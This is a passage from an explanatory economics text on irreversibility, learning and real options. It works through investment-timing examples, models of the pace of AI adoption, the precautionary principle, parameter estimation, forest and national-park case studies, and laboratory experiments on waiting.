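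One way to measure the effect of learning is to compare what later news is worth to someone who has acted with what it is worth to someone who has waited. If it is worth more to the person who has acted, the prospect of news strengthens the case for acting now.

Two invented problems show that the comparison can favour either waiting or acting now. In both, there is an even chance that the environment is sensitive to pollution, and the decision-maker will learn in ten years whether it is.

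- A town can treat its sewage for $3 million a decade and can stop at any time. If the lake is sensitive, a single untreated decade will do $16 million of permanent damage.
- A government can fit power stations with equipment that costs $6 million, lasts two decades and has no resale value. If the climate is sensitive, emissions will do $4 million of damage if they occur in the first decade and $16 million if they occur in the second. The gases stay in the air.

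The table gives the expected cost of each plan in millions of dollars, without discounting.

| Problem | Act now, learn nothing | Act now, then learn | Wait, learn nothing | Wait, then learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 6 | 4.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Power stations | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

If the decision-makers will learn nothing more, acting now is better for both the sewage and the power stations. The prospect of learning more strengthens the case for treating the sewage now, because the town can stop if the news is good. For the power stations, it makes waiting the better choice, because the government can still prevent most of the damage later and will buy the equipment only if it needs it.

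In the power station example, buying the equipment and emitting the gases are both irreversible. If the government could resell the equipment at full price after good news and remove the gases for free after bad news, acting and waiting would each cost $3 million. Being unable to resell adds an expected $3 million to the cost of acting, and being unable to remove the gases adds an expected $2 million to the cost of waiting. The government should therefore wait, because waiting costs $5 million and acting costs $6 million. If first-decade emissions did $7 million of damage instead of $4 million, waiting would cost $6.5 million and the government should act.

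Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described the same tension in climate policy. A society may want to emit less today to avoid lasting environmental harm, or invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting money on equipment it turns out not to need. Some economists had argued that the irreversibility effect calls for larger cuts in emissions when better information is on the way. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot establish whether those economists were right. When Ulph and Ulph added learning about damage to an existing empirical model, it reduced the optimal cut in current emissions for most parameter values.

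Fisher and Narain (2003), in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*, estimated separately how sunk capital and long-lasting gases affect the best early investment in emission cuts. Sunk capital reduced it, and long-lasting gases increased it. It was also higher if the risk of damage depended on the amount of gas in the air. Sunk capital had the strongest effect of the three.

The earlier model in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) gives the opposite ranking of the effects. It describes a long-run steady state without learning, in which society only replaces equipment as it wears out. Since nobody in that state wants to turn equipment back into consumption, being unable to do so makes no difference, but a longer-lasting pollutant still calls for more investment. Narain and Fisher thought how soon and how strictly to cut emissions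 was the more pressing question for climate policy, and their 2003 model addresses it more directly.

None of these results means that governments should put off all emissions cuts. Ulph and Ulph compared the best cuts with and without learning, and the best cut with learning can still be large. The models are more than twenty years old. The balance between the two effects depends on what equipment costs and how much damage is at stake.

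Waiting is most likely to be a mistake when, as with the lake, people can stop the protective measure cheaply but cannot repair the damage. Where both the measure and the damage are hard to undo, an analyst can estimate the expected loss from each, as with the power stations.

### When the opportunity may not last

In the valley example, developing now was worth 11, and preserving the valley until its value was known was worth 14. Suppose the chance to develop disappears before the second period with probability *p*. If it does, the planner has to keep the valley whatever its value, which is worth 8 on average. Preserving is therefore worth 14(1 − *p*) + 8*p*, or 14 − 6*p*, and is better than developing now only if *p* is below one half.

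The general break-even probability is

*p*∗ = (value of waiting − value of acting now) / (value of waiting − value of never acting)

For the $800 widget factory, this is 86/386, or 22 percent. The firm can tolerate less risk than the planner because it would be left with nothing, while the planner would still have a wild valley.

For a firm that can invest at any time, a constant yearly probability *h* of losing the opportunity works like a higher discount rate on the opportunity. The quadratic equation for *b* becomes

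½σ²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − δ)*b* − (*r* + *h*) = 0

With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, the investment threshold was twice the project's cost. It falls to about 1.5 times the cost if *h* is 10 percent and 1.3 times if *h* is 25 percent. So even a firm with a one-in-four chance each year of losing its opportunity should not invest as soon as the NPV turns positive.

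If the expiry date is known, the firm can safely wait until then, but its threshold for investing should fall as the date approaches. In this example, the threshold falls to the project's cost when the right expires.

The threat of a rival is a reason to invest early only if doing so would keep the rival out or protect the firm's profits. If the rival will enter anyway and drive down the price, its entry is the kind of bad news that favors waiting under Bernanke's rule. For instance, the widget price might fall to $50 because a competitor opened a factory.

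A decision-maker may also be able to secure the opportunity without committing to the project, for example by paying to extend a lease or a permit. The planner in the valley should pay up to 6*p* for such a guarantee if *p* is below one half. Above one half, the planner should pay no more than 3, because developing now is an alternative.

### When only action brings information

As with oil under a wilderness, a firm may find out what a project costs only by starting it. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) divides uncertainty about construction costs into two kinds. Input-cost uncertainty concerns the prices of labor and materials, and government rules that change how much of them a project needs. These prices and rules change whether or not the firm builds. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material the work will take at given prices. The firm finds this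 out only by doing the work.

Pindyck gives a small example of each. In the first, a project will be worth $2.80 when finished. The first phase costs $1, and there is an even chance that the project will need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost is $3, so the NPV is −$0.20. The firm would learn nothing by waiting, but it can start and then abandon the project if it turns out to need the second phase. Starting is therefore worth −1 + ½ × 2.80 = $0.40.

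In the second example, a project costs $3 today and will be worth $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal odds. Investing now gains $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls gains ½ × 1.2 = $0.60. (The interest rate is zero in both examples.)

In Pindyck's full model, the expected cost of completing the project, *K*, changes according to

*dK* = −*I* *dt* + β√(*IK*) *dz* + γ*K* *dw*

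Here *I* is the rate of spending, and *dz* and *dw* are independent random shocks. When the firm stops spending, the technical term, with β, disappears, but the input-cost term, with γ, remains. If there is only technical uncertainty and no discounting, the firm should start any project with an expected cost below (1 + ½β²) times its value. For example, when the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost, the firm should start projects expected to cost up to 20 percent more than they are worth.

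Input-cost uncertainty usually has the larger effect. Pindyck estimated both for American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident. Changing regulations were then the main source of input-cost uncertainty. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an average expected cost of $1,435. The table gives the highest expected cost at which a utility should build.

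| Technical uncertainty (β) | No input-cost uncertainty | Low (γ = 7%) | High (γ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,550 | $1,251 | $867 |
| Low (0.24) | $1,609 | $1,260 | $871 |
| High (0.59) | $1,881 | $1,293 | $887 |

If the only uncertainty was technical, a utility should have built the average plant. With even a little uncertainty about input costs, it should have waited, and at the high level of input-cost uncertainty it should have stopped work on some plants that were well under way.

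Technical uncertainty is the reason for a pilot project, a small first step that the firm can learn from and can abandon. Pindyck cites a study of demonstration plants for synthetic fuel, which found that learning about costs could justify building them early. An engineering study can sometimes supply part of the same information without construction.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying an AI system now, running a pilot and waiting. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, assumes that a pilot makes the company better at using whatever system is available later. A pilot is then better than waiting if that added ability is worth more than the pilot costs. Suppose a system will be worth either 15 or 5 next year, with equal odds, and costs 10 to deploy. The company would deploy it only if it turned out to be worth 15, so waiting is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5. If a pilot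 would make the system a fifth more valuable to the company, the expected gain would rise to ½ × 8 = 4, so the company should pay up to 1.5 for the pilot. Greater uncertainty about future systems raises the value of both piloting and waiting.

A pilot may take time to produce results. *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (2019) models a decision-maker who can add capacity but never reduce it, and who learns the consequences of each addition gradually. Information from one step may therefore still be arriving when the next is due, which is a reason to space the steps out.

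To tell whether a pilot is worth considering, a decision-maker can ask whether the missing information would arrive even if work on the project stopped. If so, the usual argument for waiting applies. If not, the choice is between a small step such as a pilot, a full commitment and giving up the project.

### Two views on how fast to adopt AI

Economists disagree about which kind of learning applies to AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a new technology's dangers as time passes, however little it uses the technology. In their model, the technology makes output grow faster but may cause a disaster, after which some industries that had adopted it could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best plan is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and speed up adoption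 later.

In their numerical example, the initial probability that the technology will lead to disaster is 20 percent, and if it will, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40. If disaster struck, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage would be one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

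Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to present output, so a short delay matters less. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) allows that adoption may be irreversible but questions the assumption that harms can be discovered without it. Laboratory tests may miss harms that come from how people respond to AI, such as the effects of a new social media algorithm on behavior. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

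The table applies the model to a technology that brings a benefit of 1 per period at full adoption and, if harmful, damage of 4. Results in the next period count for 90 percent as much as results today. In the last column, testing has a 50 percent chance of revealing a harm even with no adoption. Some formulas in Gans's draft contain slips, so the figures are calculated directly from its payoffs.

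| Chance that AI is harmful | Best initial adoption without learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from tests, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If society can reverse adoption, the chance to learn from use is a reason to adopt a technology that looks like a bad bet, because society can drop it if it proves harmful. If adoption is irreversible, that chance makes optimists more careful and moderate pessimists more willing to try the technology. Learning from tests never speeds up adoption.

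The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their assumption is a simplification and that learning from early use could justify experiments in a few industries. The models suit different harms. Researchers may be able to find out in a laboratory whether a system gives dangerous instructions, but they cannot easily observe there what it does to schools or elections.

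Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in one model. A regulator oversees a company that knows at least as much as the regulator and either gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. Using only its own information, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and makes that path an upper limit. The limit changes as new information arrives.

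Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a better worst-case result than the limit, whatever the company knows and however large its bias toward risk. If a company biased toward risk chooses to stay below the limit, it must see a reason for caution that would also persuade the regulator. The limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

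The regulator still has to estimate benefits and harms to decide how high the limit should be, and the theorem assumes that the regulator can enforce it. As in the two earlier models, the main harm from delay is the loss of benefits in the meantime. People who want faster adoption sometimes argue that delay also does permanent harm, for instance by letting a rival country take an irreversible lead. To assess that argument, an analyst would have to add to these models an opportunity that can disappear, and ask whether moving faster would prevent its loss.

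### Whether precaution rules out every choice

The precautionary principle holds that society should guard against serious or irreversible harm even before scientists are certain of it. Strong versions forbid any step that might cause serious harm until someone has proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions forbid every option. Blocking a nuclear power plant may mean burning more coal, and delaying a drug may harm the patients it would have helped. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook the risks of one option.

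It is best to treat irreversibility as a cost to weigh against others, rather than as grounds for a ban. A strong precautionary rule would forbid both choices for the power stations, since one wastes equipment and the other leaves gases in the air permanently. Comparing the expected losses of $3 million and $2 million favours the choice with the smaller loss. Sunstein has accepted a limited precautionary principle, under which society pays a premium to keep its options open when a loss would be irreversible.

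Gollier and colleagues likewise interpret the precautionary principle as a claim about learning, namely that society should take more care today if it expects science to progress. In their model this is true for some preferences but not others, so an analyst has to establish in each case whether precaution is justified. The reply to Sunstein's objection works only if someone can estimate, at least roughly, the losses from each choice.

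## Estimating the inputs for a real decision

Applying these rules to an actual dam or factory requires five inputs: what the decision-maker cannot undo, which uncertainty affects the choice, how soon it will resolve, the cost of waiting, and the discount rate. Market data give good estimates of only some of these, and a bad estimate can reverse the recommendation.

### What is irreversible and what is uncertain

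Irreversibility is a matter of degree. For a machine, it is the purchase price minus the resale price. For a contract, it is the cancellation fee, and for land, it is the cost of restoration and the time it takes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for judging public spending, tells analysts to ignore money already spent but to count what existing assets could earn in another use. An analyst who overstates irreversibility makes waiting look too attractive. In the widget factory example, waiting was no longer the better choice once the resale price exceeded $740.

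Protecting nature can also involve sunk costs. Messina and Bosetti (2003), in *Uncertainty and Option Value in Land Allocation Problems*, point out that European planners often deal with land that is already degraded, so creating a nature park requires unrecoverable spending on restoration. In their model, a planner can develop the land, restore it, or leave it alone for now, and only leaving it alone keeps the other two choices open.

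An uncertainty matters for timing only if news about it could change the choice. A quick way to test this is to calculate the switching value, the level of a variable at which the preferred option stops being the best value for money. If a mine would remain worth building at any plausible copper price, the analyst can use the average price and spend the research budget on something else.

### How soon the uncertainty resolves

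In a two-period model, the analyst has to specify when the news will arrive, for example when a survey ends or a court rules. Suppose the widget price stays at $100 until the news arrives, then rises to $150 or falls to $50. Waiting is worth $386 if the news takes one year, $351 if it takes two, $319 if it takes three and $290 if it takes four. Building now is worth $300 in every case, so the firm should wait if the news will take three years or less. Research often takes longer than planned, and an analyst who believes an optimistic timetable will recommend waiting too often.

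A firm that watches a constantly changing price has no such date. The volatility then determines how much news arrives each year.

### Volatility and the cost of waiting

To estimate the volatility of a price, an analyst can take the standard deviation of its weekly proportional changes and multiply by √52. This estimate is precise when there are plenty of data. If the true volatility is 20 percent and the price follows a random walk, 25 years of weekly prices give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.4 percentage points. The larger danger is using the volatility of the product's price in the threshold formula, which needs the volatility of the project's value. The project's volatility can be much higher than the price's if running costs are fixed.

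The payout rate is what an investor gives up each year by waiting, as a share of the asset's value. For an apartment building, it is roughly the yearly rent, after expenses, divided by the building's price. For a commodity, it can be estimated from futures prices. If copper costs $100 today, the interest rate is 4 percent and a contract for delivery in a year costs $98, someone who buys copper now and stores it pays $104 with interest, $6 more than the contract price. Holding the metal must therefore bring benefits worth $6 after storage costs, such as protection against running out. Economists call this the net convenience yield.

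Without such a market, the analyst has to estimate the payout rate by subtracting the project's expected growth from the return investors require. Expected growth is very hard to estimate because the average growth of a price series depends only on its first and last prices, so recording prices more often doesn't help. With 20 percent volatility and 25 years of data, the standard error is 4 percentage points. In the earlier example, with a payout rate of 4 percent, the firm should invest when the project is worth twice its cost. If the true payout rate were one standard error higher, at 8 percent, the threshold would be 1.4 times the cost, and if it were one standard error lower, at zero, the firm should never invest.

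### Random walk or mean reversion

McDonald and Siegel's model treats a project's value as a random walk, in which shocks are permanent. Many commodity prices seem instead to drift back toward an average, because high prices attract new producers and low prices drive some out. Insley and Wirjanto (2008), in *Contrasting two approaches in real options valuation*, describe the price of lumber this way:

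*dP* = η(*P̄* − *P*) *dt* + σ*P* *dz*

*P̄* is the long-run average price and η is the speed at which the price returns to it. If η is 0.35 a year, half of any gap between the price and *P̄* closes in about two years on average.

The choice of process matters most for long-lived projects. Suppose a forest yields one unit of lumber a year forever, the price is at its average, and the owner discounts at 4 percent. A 10 percent rise in the price raises the value of the forest's revenue by 10 percent if the price follows a random walk, but by only about 1 percent if half the rise fades in two years. An analyst who wrongly assumes a random walk will overstate the project's volatility and usually set the investment threshold too high.

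Insley and Wirjanto estimated their equation from weekly prices of two-by-fours in Toronto. Fast mean reversion shows up in such data, but slow reversion is hard to detect. If prices take ten years to close half the gap to their long-run average, twenty years of prices can look just like a random walk. The analyst then has to rely on knowledge of the industry, such as how quickly new producers can enter, and should test the decision under both mean reversion and a random walk.

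### The discount rate and spanning

For public projects, the government usually sets the discount rate. HM Treasury's rate is 3.5 percent a year after inflation for the first 30 years, 3 percent for years 31 to 75, and 2.5 percent after that. For effects on life and health, it is 1.5 percent. Analysts count a project's risks separately, as costs.

With option pricing, a firm can use the riskless interest rate, provided that traded assets track the project's risk. Economists call this condition spanning. It is often only partly met, and the firm then has to allow for risk in some other way. Futures markets exist for lumber, for example, but Insley and Wirjanto note that the contracts run for less than a year, while trees take 40 to 70 years to mature. A stand of trees also yields several products, and the futures cover only lumber.

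If the commodity's price changes cannot be matched using its own futures, the analyst can estimate the market price of risk, λ, which is the extra return investors require per unit of volatility. Option pricing then lowers the price's expected growth rate by λ times the price's volatility and discounts at the riskless rate. Dynamic programming leaves the expected growth rate unchanged and discounts at a higher rate, ρ, which analysts usually hold constant.

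Insley and Wirjanto proved that the two methods give the same value if and only if

ρ = *r* + λ*s*

Here *r* is the riskless rate and *s* is the volatility of the opportunity's own value. Subtracting one method's differential equation from the other's shows that the two values coincide only when this equation holds. So if λ is constant and not zero, a constant discount rate is correct only if the opportunity is always equally risky.

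McDonald and Siegel's firm meets this condition. The value of its opportunity is *aV*^*b*, so a 1 percent rise in the project's value always raises the opportunity's value by about *b* percent. A deadline, a mean-reverting price or a fixed yearly cost generally breaks this pattern, so no constant rate is right in those cases.

Some risks have no market. The economist Eduardo Schwartz argued that an analyst seeking a project's market value should still adjust its expected growth, using a model of how investors price risk, because a personal discount rate cannot give a market value. Messina and Bosetti instead use option pricing for the price of what a developer would sell. For the ecological quality of a restored park, which has no market, they take probabilities from experts and discount for uncertainty according to the decision-maker's own attitude to risk. With their utility function, a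 park with an even chance of being worth $100 million or nothing is worth $38 million to a decision-maker with a risk tolerance of $100 million, and almost $49 million to one with a tolerance of $1 billion.

### A commercial forest in Ontario

Insley and Wirjanto applied both methods to a stand of jack pine in Ontario's boreal forest. The owner decides when to cut the trees, replants, and faces the same decision again with each new stand. Preparing, planting and tending a hectare costs $1,050, nearly all of it in the first five years. Cutting the timber and taking it to the mill costs $47 per cubic meter, and the best logs initially sell for $60. The price reverts to its average, with a volatility of 27 percent, and the riskless rate is 3 percent.

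Insley and Wirjanto had no long-dated futures from which to estimate the market price of risk, λ, so they tried several values. For dynamic programming, they set the constant discount rate at 3 percent plus λ times the price volatility.

| Market price of risk | Discount rate in dynamic programming | Land value compared with option pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.27% | 16% lower |
| 0.05 | 4.35% | 55% lower |

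The gap is wide because the income is so far in the future. A payment of $100 due in 60 years is worth $17 today at 3 percent and only $8 at 4.35 percent. Option pricing also adjusts for risk by lowering expected price growth, but prices' tendency to return to their average largely offsets this adjustment.

Yet the prices at which the owner should harvest differed by no more than 2 percent between the two methods. Insley and Wirjanto conclude that analysts should use option pricing even if they have to guess the market price of risk. Their results support this for someone buying the land, but an owner who only wants to know when to harvest would have lost little by using the simpler method. The loss may be larger in other projects.

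### A national park in Thailand

*Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests* (Albers, Fisher and Hanemann, 1995) values Khao Yai National Park in central Thailand and a small adjoining area. It divides the land into four plots and time into three periods of 12 years, the horizon that eucalyptus plantation investors use. In each period, a manager can preserve a plot, allow small-scale shifting cultivation, or develop it for permanent farming and eucalyptus. Development is irreversible, and cultivated land cannot return to full preservation within the model.

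The estimates of preservation benefits came from earlier studies of the park. The benefits include irrigation water, tourism, forest products, and erosion protection, which is valued at the cost of replacing the nutrients that nearby farms would otherwise lose. Future preservation benefits are either high, if the park keeps a viable elephant population, or low, if tourism declines. Albers and colleagues took the value of the elephants from a survey of what people would pay to preserve them in Thailand, and assigned 10 percent of that value to the park because it has 10 percent of the country's wild elephants. They assumed that the high state has a probability of 50 percent in the second period and 25 percent in the third.

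The table gives their figures for plot 3, the 1,043 square kilometers at the park's center. The amounts are present values at a 10 percent discount rate, apparently in millions of baht.

| Use of plot 3 | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation, high state | 654 | 290 | 108 |
| Preservation, low state | 654 | 155 | 49 |
| Shifting cultivation, if begun in that period | 416 | 133 | 42 |
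| Development | 828 | 265 | 85 |

Albers and colleagues report that a manager who ignores future information would develop plot 3, while one who allows for it would preserve the plot. Both would preserve the forest around it (plot 2), develop the degraded outer edge, and use the small adjoining area for shifting cultivation. The option value was only 1.6 percent of the land's total value, but including it changed the decision for about half the park.

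The printed figures do not reproduce this result. Developing plot 3 at once is worth 828 + 265 + 85, or 1,179 before rounding. A manager who preserves it and learns nothing would develop it in the second period, for a total of 1,004. One who learns whether benefits are high or low would keep the forest in the second period if they were high and develop it if they were low, for a total of 1,019. Developing at once is best in both cases, and the same calculation favors developing plot 2. The figures do reproduce the reported choices for the other two plots.

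Learning would change the decision on plot 3 only if preservation earned between 813 and 828 in the first period, instead of 654. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to set up such a valuation than as evidence of what Thailand should have done. It also shows that a small option value can matter only within a narrow range of preservation benefits.

Other inputs had larger effects in the reported results. With a discount rate of zero, both managers preserved plot 3, and at 20 percent neither preserved anything. If the eucalyptus plantations failed after two periods, even the manager who ignored future information preserved plot 3.

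*A Spatial-Intertemporal Model for Tropical Forest Management* (Albers, 2001) later revalued the park using five-year periods and assumed that cultivated land could recover. The option value fell to 0.03 percent of the total, 2,240 million baht. It affected the choice for one plot only if the probability of the high state was between about 3 and 6 percent. The benefits of keeping neighboring plots wild together, such as larger habitats, mattered far more. Option value mattered more over 30 years than over 15, at least for a manager who ignored these links between plots.

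The OECD describes a similar finding from Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than how analysts valued the forest's global benefits. By contrast, it cites a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the compensation people wanted for committing now, instead of learning for another year, was over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. That figure is uncertain because the survey had only 158 respondents.

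### What official guidance asks for

The OECD advises analysts to compare waiting with committing immediately and to draw the choices as a decision tree. It considers the size of quasi-option value less important than whether allowing for delay changes the decision.

HM Treasury also recommends decision trees where choices are sequential and costly to reverse. It lists real options analysis among its advanced methods and suggests it for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, especially to see whether designers can build in flexibility. But it warns that the method usually requires probabilities, which can give results "spurious accuracy". It doesn't require the method or prescribe a formula, but it does expect switching values as part of the minimum for the preferred option.

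Switching values can also reduce the need for exact probabilities. Suppose a town needs a sea wall and will know in 20 years whether the sea is rising fast. If it is, the town will need a high wall. The costs below are invented and in millions of pounds. The last two columns assume a 50% chance of a fast rise.

| Plan | Cost now | Cost in year 20 if the sea rises fast | Expected present cost at 3.5% | Expected present cost at 7% |
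|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall, replaced if necessary | 60 | 85 | 81 | 71 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised if necessary | 70 | 40 | 80 | 75 |
| High wall now | 85 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

At HM Treasury's discount rate of 3.5 percent, the wide foundations are the cheapest plan if the probability of a fast rise is between 44 and 75 percent, so the town only has to judge whether the probability is in that range. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the foundations are worth their cost only if the probability is above 86 percent. The discount rate therefore deserves as much attention as the climate forecast in this case.

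### Projects that nobody abandons

All these calculations assume that people will act on new information. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that firms do so when they invest in stages. The holder of a share option can see its market value and must decide by a fixed date. A team developing a new technology has neither a market price nor a deadline, and its own work affects the outcome. If one version fails, the team can propose another version or another market, and nobody can prove that the project will never succeed. The firm may then keep funding the project, although the option was valuable only because the firm could stop.

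Adner and Levinthal conclude that real options analysis suits projects for which managers can set goals, deadlines and stopping criteria in advance. They acknowledge that a firm following such rules may discard unexpected discoveries along with a failed project.

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply that abandonment is only one source of flexibility. A firm can also change a project's size or direction. They add that criteria fixed at the start reflect only what managers knew then, so a firm that learns should be free to revise them. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answer that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

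Starting Pindyck's two-phase project is worth $0.40 if the firm always stops in the half of cases where the second phase would cost $1.20 more than the finished project is worth. If the firm carries on in those cases with probability *a*, starting is worth $0.40 − $0.60*a*. The project is not worth starting if the firm would carry on in more than two-thirds of those cases.

The objection is therefore a reason to estimate one more input, the probability that the firm will really stop, perhaps from its record with earlier projects. It applies much less to simple waiting, because a firm that has not yet built its factory has nothing to abandon. Adner and Levinthal themselves regard "wait and see" decisions as the method's best fit.

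### When the probabilities are unknown

Adner and Levinthal also distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from what economists call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, where they are not. An analyst may have no good basis for choosing a single growth rate or volatility. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007), by Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki, models a firm that considers a range of probability distributions and judges each plan by the worst of them. They found that greater ambiguity makes an investment opportunity less valuable, whereas greater risk makes it more valuable.

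The earlier threshold formula illustrates the difference. A factory costs $1 million and now earns $40,000 a year, and the firm discounts at 4 percent. The first row assumes no growth in earnings, as the firm expects, and volatility of 20 percent. The second assumes that earnings shrink by 2 percent a year, which the firm fears could happen. The third keeps the no-growth forecast but raises volatility to 30 percent.

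| Case | Value of the opportunity today | Yearly earnings at which to build | Project value at which to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $250,000 | $80,000 | $2.0 million |
| More ambiguity | $55,000 | $95,000 | $1.6 million |
| More risk | $360,000 | $111,000 | $2.8 million |

Both changes lead the firm to wait for higher earnings, greater risk because it makes the option to wait more valuable, and ambiguity because it makes the factory itself look worse. The required project value falls in the second row because the firm's pessimism has already lowered its estimate of what any given earnings are worth.

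In this calculation, the firm never becomes more confident about the growth rate. The OECD points out that waiting may also reveal more about the probabilities themselves, which are largely unknown for climate catastrophes, for example. This is another reason to wait if delay does little harm.

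## Comparing the rule with what people and firms do

Managers rarely calculate an investment threshold, but they may still wait about as long as they should under the theory, because they have learned to from experience or because they follow a rule of thumb that gives similar results. Economists have looked for this behavior in laboratory experiments and in records of mines and oil wells, and have asked managers how they decide.

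### Laboratory experiments

Henry's irreversibility effect predicts that people who expect to learn more will commit less at first. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this with students who made two choices, the first presented as a choice of portfolio and the second as an investment. They observed how much flexibility the students kept for the second. The students reacted to the prospect of information as Henry predicted.

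In a companion paper, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) found the same effect without making specific assumptions about how people decide, and concluded that it is compatible with behavior that does not maximize expected utility. People can therefore show the effect without reasoning like the planner in Henry's model. They can also change their choices in the right direction and still commit much too early.

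In *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007) turned McDonald and Siegel's model into a computer game to measure how long people wait. A journal published the study in 2009 as *Learning to wait*. Sixty-nine undergraduates in California each played six practice rounds and then 80 rounds for money.

In each round, the computer set the cost of a project between 50 and 110 points. The project's value started at that cost and moved up or down five times a second, with a slight upward trend. A player could invest at any moment and earn the value minus the cost. At every step there was a 0.3 or 0.7 percent chance, depending on the version, that the project would disappear, and a player who had not yet invested would earn nothing. This risk took the place of a discount rate.

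Each player saw one of four versions, which differed in the size of the steps, the strength of the trend and the risk of losing the project. The best policy was to wait until the project was worth 18, 49, 50 or 80 percent more than it cost, depending on the version. In more than half of the rounds, the project disappeared before the player invested. This happened more often to patient players, so an average of the completed investments would make people look hastier than they were. Oprea and colleagues corrected for this with a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early.

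The table gives their corrected averages. The last two columns use the earlier formula for the value of a waiting plan, assuming a player who always invested at the average threshold.

| Version | Best threshold, above cost | Average in rounds 1–20 | Average in rounds 61–80 | Expected earnings lost, rounds 1–20 | Expected earnings lost, rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 16% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
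| Medium A | 49% | 26% | 37% | 11% | 3% |
| Medium B | 50% | 31% | 40% | 7% | 2% |
| High | 80% | 48% | 80% | 7% | Under 1% |

In all four versions, players at first invested too early on average, though only slightly in the Low version, and they corrected some or all of this error with practice. Even at the start, they held out for more than the NPV rule requires. In the High version, someone who invested at 5 percent above cost would have earned only about a fifth of what the best policy earns. The players' smaller errors reduced their earnings only slightly, which may be one reason they had not fully corrected these errors in the Medium versions by the last 20 rounds.

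The average in the High version is misleading because the players' thresholds moved further apart with practice. Their standard deviation rose from 21 percentage points in the first 20 rounds to 82 in the last 20. By the end, some players were waiting far too long, while others still invested early.

Players also reacted too weakly to differences between the versions. Larger steps, which make the value more volatile, should have raised the threshold by 32 percentage points on average but raised it by only 22. A higher risk of losing the project should have lowered it by 31 points but lowered it by only 20. Oprea and colleagues calculated that risk aversion could explain little of the early investing.

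The players seem to have learned by reacting to their last result. If they had invested too early in hindsight, they waited for a higher value in the next round, and if they had lost a project, they settled for a lower one. In simulations by Oprea and colleagues, players who followed this pattern for 300 rounds ended up close to the best threshold in every version. The real players appeared to react more strongly to a lost project than to an equally costly early investment, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the simulated players reacted equally to both, they ended up much further from the best threshold in three of the four versions, so good results depended partly on a bias that happened to suit the game.

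A firm would find it harder to learn this way. The players made 80 similar decisions in about two hours and could watch the project's value after investing. A company that builds a steel plant once in twenty years gets little practice, and it may never find out what would have happened if it had waited.

Two other experiments suggest that the basic response also occurs outside this game. Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, cites work by List and Haigh (2010) in which both students and professional traders generally changed the timing of their investments when payoffs became more or less uncertain. Corrigan (2004), in *Is the Experimental Auction a Dynamic Market?*, studied bids for a purchase that people could also make outside the auction. In theory, buyers should bid less if they could easily buy later, and more if they could easily reverse the purchase. The bids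 varied with people's beliefs about delay and reversal, consistent with the theory.

### What buyers pay for the right to wait

Prices also give evidence of whether buyers value the option to wait. If they do, undeveloped land should sell for more than the profit from building on it at once. In *When are real options exercised?* (1999), Moel and Tufano cite a 1993 study by Laura Quigg as showing that the option to delay development helps explain real estate prices. Kellogg cites Paddock, Siegel and Smith (1988), who found that option pricing predicted the value of oil leases more accurately than NPV did.

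These results suggest that buyers pay for flexibility, but not that they use it well. An owner can pay a fair price for a vacant lot and then build too soon. Land can also sell for more than the profit from building on it immediately because buyers expect rents to rise. In that case, they are paying for simple option value, which doesn't depend on learning anything.

### Closing and reopening gold mines

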